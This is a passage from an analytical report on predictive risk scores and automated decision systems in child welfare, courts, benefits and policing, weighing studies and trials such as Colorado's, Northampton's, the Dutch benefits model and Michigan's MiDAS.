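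Eiermann and colleagues saw no such resistance in Douglas County. They suggest this was because the tool was new and because caseworkers tend to have shorter careers and less power than judges. Allegheny's workers did feel that managers were monitoring them, but some responded by going along with scores they disagreed with. People in more secure positions may be freer to resist, but these workplaces differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test this.

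Judges can also ignore a tool without feeling threatened by it. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Since July 2020, the state's courts have had a tool that estimates a defendant's chance of a new conviction within three years of release. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized this tool.

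Pruss traces the problem to how the commission designed and introduced the tool. Years of public criticism had led the commission to remove most of what judges would have seen. The final version displays "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" otherwise. The "Additional Information" message is meant to prompt the judge to order a report on the defendant's background, but it doesn't indicate whether the risk is low or high. Counties also had very different practices for ordering such reports, and the commission had trouble getting information about the tool to judges.

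Pruss approached 86 judges, and the 15 who took part probably knew more about risk tools than most, so their lack of interest is harder to blame on unfamiliarity with such tools in general. The commission's own early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentencing, and the interviews offer an explanation. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare*, a study of two county agencies, also found that staff's views of a tool's usefulness depended on how complex it was and how the agency introduced and communicated it.

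### How much a few interviews can establish

Kawakami and colleagues watched a screener in Allegheny give in to a high score that the rules did not require anyone to follow. One clear observation is enough to show that this happens there, but finding out how often would take a much larger sample. Not seeing a habit in a small study is also weak evidence that no one has it. If one worker in ten had a certain habit, a random sample of 13 workers would include nobody with it about a quarter of the time.

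Researchers rarely get a random sample. In Saxena and Guha's study, 16 participants (80 percent) said that CANS had harmed social work practice. Participants were chosen partly for their experience, in a field where most case managers quit within two years. Newer staff might think differently, or might never have done the job without the tool.

Large datasets cover many workers but don't record their reasons. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national child-protection records from 2010 to 2023, found that counties that adopted screening algorithms did not investigate more reports but did confirm a smaller share of allegations. It argues that workers short of time had begun to follow the algorithm by default. The Douglas County teams did nearly the reverse. Workers elsewhere may well be more deferential, but the records cannot show this. The share of confirmed allegations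 could also fall if a county started investigating milder cases or demanding stronger evidence.

Transcripts of real discussions avoid some of the problems with interviews, since nobody has to remember or justify a decision afterward. But they record only what people say aloud. If a caseworker sees a score of 19 and quietly reads the next report more carefully, the transcript won't show it. Transcripts also can't show whether the child was later safe.

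### What parents and defendants think

Nearly all the people in these studies were officials, and parents appear mainly in what caseworkers say or write about them. Saxena and colleagues concluded that parents were under excessive surveillance and had little say in decisions, but they based this on caseworkers' notes rather than parents' own accounts.

Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked affected people more directly. For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, they held seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child-welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that predictive models would continue or worsen the system's existing problems. They suggested using data to support families and proposed alternatives that needed little or no technology. The group was small and included workers, so the study cannot show how common these views are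 among parents. But the researchers asked whether agencies should use such models at all, which studies of how staff use an existing tool tend to leave out.

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) covers parents and social workers. According to Kawakami and colleagues, its participants came from across the United States and did not necessarily have experience with such tools, so their answers are better evidence of what people consider fair than of how a score affects a family.

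Pruss hired two consultants from a group that campaigns against life imprisonment, one of whom had been in prison, to help write the questions for judges. One consultant feared that the tool would make judges more likely to ignore a defendant's humanity and personal circumstances. In fact, the judges ignored the tool. A parent in Allegheny has more reason to worry about something similar, because some screeners there followed scores against their own judgment.

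## Did giving workers a score improve decisions and outcomes?

Workers may dismiss a score and still make better decisions after seeing it, or trust it and investigate the wrong families, so their opinions can't establish whether it helps children. To measure its effect, researchers need to compare what later happens to children in two groups of similar families, one whose workers can see a score and one whose workers cannot. Two randomized trials in child protection, one in Colorado and one in Pennsylvania, made this comparison. The results of both favor the score, but the researchers measured different outcomes, and the results suggest different explanations.

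### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* reports a trial that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers met to decide which referrals to investigate. When a family first came up, software randomly determined whether the team could look up the children's scores. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment, so the trial compares always having the score with never having it.

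The final sample had 4,681 children. Teams wrote down a score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one available. They investigated about 30 percent of children, whether or not they could see scores.

The researchers measured harm with records from Colorado's hospital association, which the child-protection agency does not control. They started counting visits 30 days after the referral, because an investigator might send a child to a doctor about an old, untreated problem. They combined six kinds of visit into a harm index: high-priority visits, injuries, emergencies that better care might have prevented, exposure to drugs or alcohol, assault or self-harm, and diagnosed maltreatment. They converted each count to standard deviations and averaged the six, so that maltreatment diagnoses, which are rare, have the same weight in the index as injuries, which are common.

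| Outcome | Difference when teams could see the score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | −0.050 | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Injury visits per 100 children | −3.4 | −7.1 to 0.3 |
| Children in the worst 1 percent of the index, per 100 | −0.9 | −1.5 to −0.3 |
| Children referred again, per 100 | −1.8 | −5.7 to 2.1 |
| Children removed from home, per 100 | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.7 |

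Injury visits fell by 21 percent, but the confidence interval just includes no change. The index fell by about a ninth of the difference in the index between children the county removed from home during the trial and those it did not. The researchers had chosen the kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them into an index. Several other ways of combining them gave similar results, most of them close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

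The largest effect was on the children with the most hospital visits. About 47 children were in the worst 1 percent, and the estimates imply that roughly 31 of them came from the group without scores and 16 from the slightly larger group with scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it depends on few children, but they use it to estimate that the tool prevented about 20 cases of maltreatment and saved the government $1.25 million, at a cost of about $280,000 over two years. They assume that each child the tool kept out of the worst 1 percent was a case of maltreatment prevented, but hospital visits alone cannot establish that.

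The headline estimate in *Better Together?* has also changed between versions, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The August 2025 version reported a 29 percent fall in injury visits, and the February 2026 version reports 21 percent. An earlier draft with the 29 percent figure measured hospital outcomes for only 3,431 children, so the larger sample probably explains much of the change.

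The random assignment had problems. CSDA, the New Zealand center that built the tool, also ran the assignment software. An error overwrote some families' original status, so the researchers dropped 238 children. The attempted fix then moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. It also assigned siblings separately if the records did not name their mother, but showed scores for the whole family if any sibling was assigned to the group with scores. A family with three such siblings therefore had a seven in eight chance of being in that group.

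The researchers adjusted for the number of siblings, and the two groups were similar before the trial. To check whether the 80 children who switched affected the result, the researchers assumed that none of these children had any relevant hospital visits. The fall in the harm index then shrank to 0.041 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.10. The errors probably did not create the result, but further problems could easily overturn it.

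Another check used families whose scores failed to load. The tool should not have helped these children, and their harm index was no better than that of the group without scores. But this check is weak because the interval is wide enough to include the main effect. Access to the score also had no detectable effect on cancer visits or total hospital visits.

### How a score could help without being followed

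Teams with access to the tool did not investigate more high-scoring children than teams without it, as they would have if high scores had simply persuaded them to investigate. With or without the tool, the share of children investigated hardly rose with the score.

There are good reasons for this. Colorado law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse within a family, even if the family has no history with the agency. It also rules out an investigation if the caller's concern would not count as abuse or neglect, however long the family's history with the agency. And the agency had investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

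Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams choose better among children with similar scores because it summarized the family's history, leaving workers more time to consider information the model lacked. For example, two children might both score 17. One has a long file from years ago, when his mother was drinking, but she is now sober and the new call is about a missed school meeting. The other has a similar file, but her father has just regained custody and a teacher has seen a bruise. A team that does not have to piece together both histories may notice more quickly that only the second child's situation has become more dangerous.

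The teams' notes fit this account. When scores were available, the share of discussions that mentioned siblings or custody rose from about 59 to 63 percent. The share that used words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent. The fall in harm occurred almost entirely among the half of children whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark.

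Two other results give more direct evidence that teams made better choices with the score. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team could see the score, though the interval for this estimate just includes zero. Random assignment had made the two groups similar at the start, and the agency did not step in after these referrals, so the teams with scores had probably picked safer children to leave alone. Among investigated children, investigators found an injury in about 11 percent when the team could see the score, compared with 6 percent when it could not. The investigators themselves did not normally know the score.

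These better choices could only reduce harm if investigations help the right children. If s is the share of children investigated, and d is the extra harm that the average investigation prevents because of better choices, then average harm across all children falls by

s × d

With s at 0.30 and a fall of 0.05 standard deviations, d must be about 0.17. That is more than a third of the gap in the harm index between children removed from home and those who were not, which is a large effect to expect from reallocating investigations. It may be possible, since Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey found that investigations reduced injuries among children near Allegheny's default threshold. A smaller effect is also well within the trial's margin of error.

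The trial cannot establish that the forecast itself caused the results. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any number may have reminded workers to think about the family's history. The trial could have tested this with a third group of teams that got a written reminder to review the history but no score. If those teams had done as well as the teams that saw scores, the county would not have needed a model.

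An early draft reported that teams with access to the score investigated fewer high-risk children and more low-risk ones. The effect was small and only weakly significant (p = 0.098), and it depended on 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow meeting where workers did not use the tool. The current version excludes these children, and the pattern disappears. The early draft is therefore not good evidence that workers act against scores.

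The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They could observe the outcome wherever this rule agreed with the workers' decision. Where workers had investigated a child and the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that closing the referral would have done no harm, which favors the rule. Where the rule would have added an investigation, they tried a range of assumptions about how much it would have helped the child. Under most realistic assumptions, children did slightly better when workers made the decisions with access to the score, but the difference was within the margin of error. The paper's abstract says that workers and the algorithm together would outperform automation, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

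The evidence on race is also less certain than the headline result suggests. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores about 43 percentage points more often than other children with scores in that range. That gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The effect was about half as large, and no longer statistically significant, when the researchers added hospital records of race or used the full 20-point score, as they had planned.

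### More placements in Northampton

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Over 14 months, supervisors decided which of 4,752 child referrals needed closer scrutiny, sometimes with a risk score beside the usual records and sometimes without. When they had the score, the highest-risk children were more likely to enter foster care and receive services, while little changed for lower-risk children. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

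How to interpret the rise in placements depends on what the score predicts. CSDA also built Northampton's tool, and according to The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool*, its score predicts the "long-term likelihood of future involvement by child welfare". CSDA's tools in Allegheny and Colorado predict placement within two years, and Northampton's may do the same, but the description does not specify. Either way, foster care and services are both forms of involvement by child welfare, so showing supervisors a high score made the kind of event it forecast more likely.

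We can't tell from the number of placements alone whether the extra ones were right. Suppose 100 children have very high scores, and the county used to remove 20 of them from their homes but removes 25 now that workers see the score. If 30 were in serious danger at home, the score may have helped officials find five children they would have missed. If only the original 20 were in serious danger, five children may have been separated from their parents needlessly.

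The drop in later reports only weakly supports the first interpretation, because placement can reduce reports by itself. Suppose 40 percent of high-scoring children would be reported again if they stayed at home, and none while in foster care. If the county removes 20 of 100 such children, 32 of the other 80 will be reported again. If it removes 30, 28 of the other 70 will be. Reports fall by an eighth, even if the ten extra children were in no more danger than those who stayed home.

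Services could reduce reports by making a home safer, or because a neighbor who knows that a social worker is visiting sees no need to call. They could also increase reports, because regular visits give professionals more chances to notice and report problems, as Holland and colleagues found in Connecticut. If reports in Northampton fell despite more visits, the fall may understate the benefit. Hospital records like those in the Colorado trial would be a better test.

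The two trials do not confirm each other's main results. In Colorado, hospital visits for injuries fell, with no detectable change in placements or later referrals. In Northampton, placements rose and later referrals fell. These results may be compatible, because the Colorado trial was too small to rule out a fall of five percentage points in the share of children referred again, or a rise of nearly half in the placement rate, which was only 3.5 percent. The score may also have influenced different decisions, since Colorado's teams were choosing which reports to investigate, while Northampton's supervisors were choosing cases for closer scrutiny.

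### Before and after the tool in Allegheny

Allegheny never ran a randomized trial of its tool, so researchers have had to compare the county before and after August 2016. Stanford University researchers Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince did this in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). Part of their evaluation used interrupted time series, which extend the trend from before a change and check whether later results depart from it. A simple version is

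y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

y is an outcome such as the share of referrals investigated, t is the month, and T is the month the tool arrived. D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The estimate of c measures any sudden jump, and d measures any change in the slope.

The weakness of this method is that c and d also include the effect of anything else that changed around the same time. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe their results as the effects of the tool "and associated policies". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) likewise calls the methods strong but less robust than a randomized trial.

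Grimon and Mills summarize the Allegheny evaluation as finding smaller racial gaps in the agency's interventions but less clear effects on children's welfare. Screening accuracy may have fallen slightly on one measure. The evaluation provides little evidence that scores make children safer, although supporters of predictive models often cite Allegheny as proof that they do.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also compared Allegheny before and after the tool was introduced. According to a summary by Haim and Vaithianathan, they found that the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions, case openings and removals from home. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, and Vaithianathan co-wrote the summary. An outside team should therefore repeat the analysis, since a before-and-after study involves many choices about which months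 and families to compare.

Allegheny's investigators never see the score, so the tool could probably narrow the racial gaps in case openings and removals only by changing which families screeners sent for investigation. But Stapleton and colleagues found that the overall racial gap in investigations hardly changed. Both findings can be true if the tool changed which Black and white children the county investigated but had little effect on how many.

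A smaller gap also isn't always better for children. The gap could shrink because the county stopped removing Black children who were safe at home, but it could also shrink because the county left more Black children in danger or removed more white children without good reason. Only data on the children's later outcomes, ideally from hospitals, can distinguish these possibilities.

### Results from many counties

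CSDA researchers built the tools in Allegheny, Northampton and both Colorado counties where researchers have studied teams of screeners. The agencies were also willing to share their data, and several were willing to let researchers run a trial. A less careful agency that bought a different model might get worse results, so studies that cover many counties are useful even though their designs are weaker.

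The largest such study, by Eiermann in 2024, compared 121 counties in eight states, some of which adopted predictive models for use during investigations. After the models were introduced, confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1 percent, mainly among low-risk children. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, the study found no clear reduction in future assessments for maltreatment. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions may have increased for children from poor families.

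Confirmed maltreatment could fall because fewer parents harmed their children, or because investigators became more willing to clear low-risk families. Clearing more of these families would be good only if they were safe. County totals cannot show which explanation is right or whether workers looked at the scores.

Effects can also differ between counties in the same state. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a 2022 study by Parker and colleagues in which predictive models led some counties to investigate more low-income families, while gaps narrowed in others. An average across counties would hide this difference, and a favorable trial in one county would not show which pattern to expect in another.

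### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin schools

Good forecasts have had uncertain benefits in education as well as child protection. For nearly a decade, Wisconsin's public schools received scores that predicted which students would drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) found that the scores ranked students accurately. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the study could not rule out that it had no effect.

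One possible reason is that a warning does not show a school how to help. Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state may not have needed individual scores to find at-risk students. These students were concentrated in certain schools and districts, so the state could have targeted help about as well by choosing schools with many struggling students.

In child protection, too, a county that wants to know what a score adds should compare it with what workers already know or could easily find out, such as the number of earlier referrals. A score can be far more accurate than guessing and still add little to that information. Even a score that adds a lot may not help anyone if the agency has no effective service to offer.

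### The claimed 23 percent fall in child deaths

Some advocates cite a much larger benefit. The PDF version of FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026), a report from a US think tank, credits predictive modeling in Los Angeles County with reducing child deaths and near-deaths by 23 percent and repeat referrals by about 20 percent. The FREOPP web page gives the same figures but attributes them to Allegheny County.

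The web page also refers readers to the Center for Safe and Stable Futures for findings on deaths, referrals and injuries. But the center's short handout, *Recognize*, gives the 23 and 20 percent figures without naming a study or county.

Los Angeles seems the more likely source. The handout says that the Los Angeles pilot improved child safety and reduced repeat reports, but mentions neither result for Allegheny. According to Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022), the pilot began in three offices in August 2021. It combined the model with extra support for high-stakes investigations, so even if deaths did fall, the support might have been the cause.

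A 23 percent fall in deaths and near-deaths means little without the counts. A county that went from 13 cases one year to ten the next would show that fall, but counts this small often vary by that much by chance. Even a fall from 130 to 100 would only just be statistically significant in a simple before-and-after comparison. Agencies should not treat the claim as evidence until someone publishes the counts, the dates and the comparison group.

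### Why workers seldom seem to change their minds

The Colorado trial found that access to a score reduced harm, but Eiermann and colleagues' transcripts from Douglas County contain only two referrals in which a high score changed a team's decision. Timing may explain part of this difference. Teams in Douglas County had usually decided by the time they checked the score. In the trial, a worker looked up the score after someone had read out the allegation, and the team then continued discussing the case. The score could therefore change which questions people asked without the team having to reverse a decision.

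Transcripts would rarely show such an influence, but the trial could detect it by comparing average outcomes for thousands of children, even if nobody can say which decisions the score changed.

Teams in the trial probably changed decisions more often than teams in Douglas County, where the decision changed for two of 207 referrals, or about one in 100. The Douglas County rate was higher among teams that could see the score. In the trial, the share of children in the worst 1 percent of the harm index fell by about nine in 1,000. Changes as rare as those in Douglas County could produce an effect of that size only if nearly every one protected a child from severe harm, which is unlikely. The changes in the trial probably went in both directions, with some children gaining an investigation and others losing one.

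The Douglas County tool may also have helped less. *Better Together?* describes another trial of a similar tool, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022), probably the one behind the Douglas County transcripts. Teams with the score spent slightly less time on each discussion, and investigation rates changed somewhat. But the trial was too weak to show whether children were better off, because the pandemic disrupted it and families could switch groups each time someone reported them.

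It is also uncertain how long any benefit lasts. In the western county where only morning teams saw scores, the effects faded after the first months. The Colorado trial found no benefit for the last quarter of children to enter it. Grimon and Mills point out that there was less time for these children's hospital visits to appear in the data, and that the county made scores available for everyone after the trial. But the results would look much the same if workers had lost interest in the score.

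## What happened when scores led to action with little human judgement?

In the Colorado and Northampton trials, workers saw a score and decided what to do about a family. Four other systems left less to human judgement. Software in Illinois sent alerts to caseworkers, the Dutch tax authority held back benefit payments, Spanish police gave women the protection set for their risk level, and Michigan's unemployment agency made fraud rulings by computer.

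### Alerts in Illinois

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services hired Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, to identify the children most likely to die or suffer a serious injury. Eckerd's software, Rapid Safety Feedback, gave children reported to the state's hotline a score from 1 to 100. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding, from the department's internal data, that more than 4,100 children were assigned a 90 percent or greater probability of death or serious injury within two years. Another finding was that 369 children, all under nine, were assigned a probability of 100 percent.

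If those probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered a serious injury. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2019) records 98 deaths in the year to June 2018, and 108 the year before, among children whose families had recent contact with the department. Some of these deaths were from natural causes. Even if the software had flagged every child who died, nearly 3,500 other flagged children would have had to suffer serious injuries for the probabilities to be right.

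Eckerd Connects later explained that a score showed how closely a child matched past victims, and that it had corrected confusing wording on the department's portal. When harm is rare, a child who closely matches past victims may still be very unlikely to be hurt. Suppose 100 of 100,000 children will be badly hurt, and a pattern fits 80 of them and 5 percent of the other children. Then 5,075 children fit the pattern, and fewer than 2 percent of them will be badly hurt.

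A high score triggered only an alert, which caseworkers could ignore. Eckerd says it had recommended that experienced reviewers, not front-line caseworkers, use the scores. The inspector general's report does not name the program, but Child Welfare Monitor's *Inspector General* identifies it as Rapid Safety Feedback. The inspector general found that the vendor had warned case managers of a risk above 90 percent in 25 to 50 percent of the cases it analyzed. Eckerd puts the share below 3 percent, or 4,100 of more than 150,000 cases over two years. The inspector general had no product to defend but gave no case counts, so the true share is uncertain.

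The program's failures came to light when children died without a warning from the software. One was Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, whom it had not rated as high risk. In April 2017, searchers found her dead under a couch at home, after 11 investigations of her family in two years. According to the Associated Press (2017), the Tribune found many data-entry errors in two such cases, and the software did not link investigations of a child to those of siblings or other adults in the home. The department's director ended the contract in December 2017 because the program "didn't seem to be predicting much".

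Eckerd said at the time that seven other states used variants of the program. Three of those states, Ohio, Indiana and Oklahoma, are among the jurisdictions that won federal money for predictive pilots in 2026, though not necessarily for the same kind of tool.

Rapid Safety Feedback only made forecasts and sent alerts, so it is weak evidence about software that acts. It is better evidence of how easily people can mistake a measure of similarity for a probability, and an agent that made the same mistake would act on it.

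### Held payments in the Netherlands

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax authority, ran a risk model every month on claims for childcare and rent benefits. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) explains how it worked. The model scored each new or changed claim from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained errors. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

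The model could not cut anyone's benefit, but its selection of a claim for review immediately affected payments. The office held back payment on a new claim, sometimes for months. On an existing claim, it kept paying the old amount and held back any increase. An employee then checked the claim without knowing the score or the reason for the review. The employee therefore could not defer to the score, but also could not notice when the model had selected a family for a bad reason.

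The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk until October 2018 for childcare claims and until April 2019 for rent claims. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. The ministry says nationality mattered less as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality.

Those examples came from the office's own reviews, which were not always reliable. If a parent failed to send a document, or the office failed to record it properly, staff could wrongly reduce the benefit. The model might then learn from a correct claim labelled as incorrect, which would create a feedback loop.

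Outsiders noticed the problem first. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A day-care center in Almere complained after half of its parents lost their benefit. Nearly all of those who lost it were of foreign descent. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began an inquiry after a tip in April 2017 and reported in July 2020. That month the benefits office permanently abandoned the model because it did not comply with privacy law. The office then began developing a replacement that could also suggest sending a letter or offering personal help.

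The benefits office later studied what happened to the people the model selected. Its report, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), counts nearly 93,000 selected claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the selected claims. The claims came from more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom the government has recognized as victims of the wider scandal over how the office treated parents. This overlap does not show that the model caused their losses.

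The study also compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that the office had checked because the benefit was large. When a parent did not fully answer a request for documents, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases in the model's group and in 14 of 197 in the other group. Overall, the study found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly. The office's own employees collected the data, but two outside professors checked the design and results.

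So parents could lose money because of strict rules and poor handling, however the office had selected them. The model affected which parents faced that risk, and a 2022 analysis found that those selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The 2024 study did not examine whether the model had selected the right people.

A person made every decision about entitlement, so holding the payment was the only action in this case that followed directly from a forecast.

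### Protection levels in Spain

Since 2007, Spain's VioGén system has estimated the risk that a man will again be violent towards his partner or former partner. Police ask the woman questions, and software turns her answers into a risk level. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues describe the original five levels, which ran from "not appreciated" to "extreme". Each level came with a standard set of police measures and a deadline for reassessment, which was 90 days at the lowest level, 60 days for low risk, 30 for medium and seven for high.

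A woman whose risk level was set too low got less protection and waited longer for the police to reassess her case. A woman who should have been rated "high" but was rated "not appreciated" could wait nearly three months for a reassessment that should have happened within a week.

Officers could raise the risk level themselves, but Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) cites a New York Times investigation that found they relied heavily on the software. That finding is less informative than a measured override rate such as Allegheny's. Even an override rate close to zero would not prove deference, because officers might have agreed with nearly every level. A better test would record officers' own judgments before they saw the software's result, then count how often they accepted a level lower than their own.

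VioGén's errors are also hard to count. If a woman's risk level is too low, the police may find out only when the man attacks again and someone reports it. If it is too high, they may never find out, because the extra protection may be what kept her safe. The number of women at each level therefore cannot show how many the system has misclassified.

Spain has since revised the system, and VioGén 2 began operating in October 2024. The Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out a new protocol for the police, which took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics of the VioGén-2* (2025). El Periódico de Ceuta reports that the new model abolishes the "not appreciated" risk level and makes the algorithm more precise. Ministry of the Interior statistics (2025) now list four risk levels,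 each with compulsory measures.

Every woman whose case the police are following should therefore now get at least the measures for low risk. This removes the old system's most dangerous kind of reassurance, but a woman at extreme risk can still be rated low. The ministry's claim of better precision needs to be tested against later attacks.

VioGén comes closer than the other three systems to acting on its own forecast, because its risk levels trigger compulsory protective measures. But people decided in advance which measures each level would require, and police officers carry them out. The dental agent in the first section chose its own response to a forecast, which VioGén cannot do.

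### Fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud, mostly by applying rules to records. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), when MiDAS found conflicting data, it sent a questionnaire to resolve the conflict and any possible intentional misrepresentation. For example, an employer might have reported wages for a week in which a worker claimed benefits. MiDAS was judging past events rather than making a forecast.

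Government Technology reports that the state charged penalties of four times the disputed amount, took money from people's wages and seized their tax refunds. Many people faced bills of tens of thousands of dollars.

Claimants could appeal to a judge, but the appeals process worked badly. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarizes a state audit that found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), a local television station that had spent a year reporting on innocent people whom MiDAS had accused. FOX 17 also reports that in the fall of 2015 the agency said its employees would start to double-check the system's findings.

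MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That report covers the first of three checks on MiDAS's accuracy. OPEN MINDS gives the result of the second, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the third.

| Who checked | Which cases | Share wrong |
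|---|---|---|
| State review, 2016 | Some of the 53,633 | 93% |
| State auditor, 2016 | Fraud findings that people appealed | 92% |
| The agency, 2017 | Those it had reviewed that year, from about 28,000 | 47.5% |

None of these percentages covers all 53,633 cases. People with good evidence of their innocence had the most reason to appeal, and the two reviews may have covered different kinds of cases. But OPEN MINDS and Government Technology both report that the system wrongly accused at least 20,000 people. If each of them had one case, at least 37 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. The cause is less clear, and officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with data converted from a 30-year-old mainframe.

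The agency kept MiDAS but began to require a person to verify every finding of fraud. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) announced plans to replace the agency's computer system. During the pandemic, MiDAS's programming had also prevented the agency from ruling that people committed fraud when they submitted false documents to qualify for emergency benefits, and from charging them the penalty.

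MiDAS acted with less human judgment than any of the other systems, but it did not act on forecasts. Its record therefore provides evidence about automated punishment and how hard it is to reverse, but little about the dangers of prediction.

### How the errors spread and stayed hidden

Software applies the same mistake to every similar case. Suppose 100 clerks share 50,000 cases equally, and each clerk has a 2 percent chance of misunderstanding an important rule. On average they will get 1,000 cases wrong. The average is the same for a program with a 2 percent chance of containing that mistake, but any one program will get either none or all 50,000 wrong.

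The clerks' mistakes are easier to notice than the program's, because a supervisor can compare one clerk's decisions with another's, while the program's decisions are all consistent. A large burst of errors can also overwhelm the courts that are supposed to correct them, as Michigan's backlog suggests. But once someone finds a fault in the software, a single change can prevent it in every later case.

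The benefit systems also left it to individuals to prove that the agency was wrong, and few Dutch claimants tried. Staff reduced or stopped benefits for roughly 56,000 or more of the 93,000 selected claims. The selected claims led to 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals, so people objected to at most about 7 percent of the decisions to reduce or stop benefits. Some people probably had no grounds to object, but others may have lacked the time, the documents or an understanding of the decision. An agency that treated a lack of objections as agreement would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

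This burden was less of a problem in the other two systems. An Illinois alert did not require parents to prove anything, although it could have drawn more attention to them. In Spain, a woman whose risk level was too low would have had to persuade an officer that she was in more danger than the software indicated.

What an agency learns about its errors also depends on who has a reason to complain. People whose false claims are paid keep quiet, so a benefits office hears mostly from those it wrongly accused. In child protection and domestic violence, a death gets attention. But most children and women who should have been protected and weren't come to no recorded harm, so their cases look like successes. An agency that responds only to the errors it hears about may make the errors it doesn't hear about more common.

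The Dutch office also reviewed some claims chosen at random. This was a partial remedy, because the office could find errors in claims that the model had scored low. Random review would not have solved the problem of lost documents, since the same staff judged the claims.

### Are these cases typical?

Most of these systems are well known because they went wrong. Suppose 5 percent of automated systems fail badly, and the public hears about 60 percent of the failures but only 2 percent of the systems that work. Out of 1,000 systems, the public would hear about 30 that failed and 19 that worked, so failures would make up 61 percent of the known systems, though only 5 percent of the total.

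Cases like these therefore help show how a system can fail, but not how often systems do. The true rate could also be higher than it appears, because nobody will add a system to a list of failures if people never learn that software selected them or if its mistakes look like ordinary bad luck.

Lists of successes can also leave out failures. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) states that agencies have "successfully implemented" predictive models over the past decade, and its key points mention no abandoned models. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes an internal report in which the same agency concludes that the benefits of these tools outweigh the risks. To support that conclusion, the agency would need to count failures as carefully as successes.

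A fair sample would have to start from a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew how they had performed. The list should include systems that never got past a trial, such as Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model. New York City's yearly report on its algorithmic tools could supply part of the list. Researchers would then choose systems from it at random and have independent reviewers check a random sample of each system's decisions, including decisions to leave people alone.

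The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 5 percent of systems failed badly, a random sample of 60 would still contain none of them about 5 percent of the time. Finding no bad failures among 10 or 20 systems would prove very little.

Finally, researchers would need to measure how often staff make mistakes doing the same work without the software. Staff investigated Semaj Crosby's family 11 times before she died, and a manager in her local office had offered a $100 gift card to whoever closed the most cases in a month. The Dutch study came closest to measuring this, and it found that claimants the model had not selected fared about as badly as those it had.

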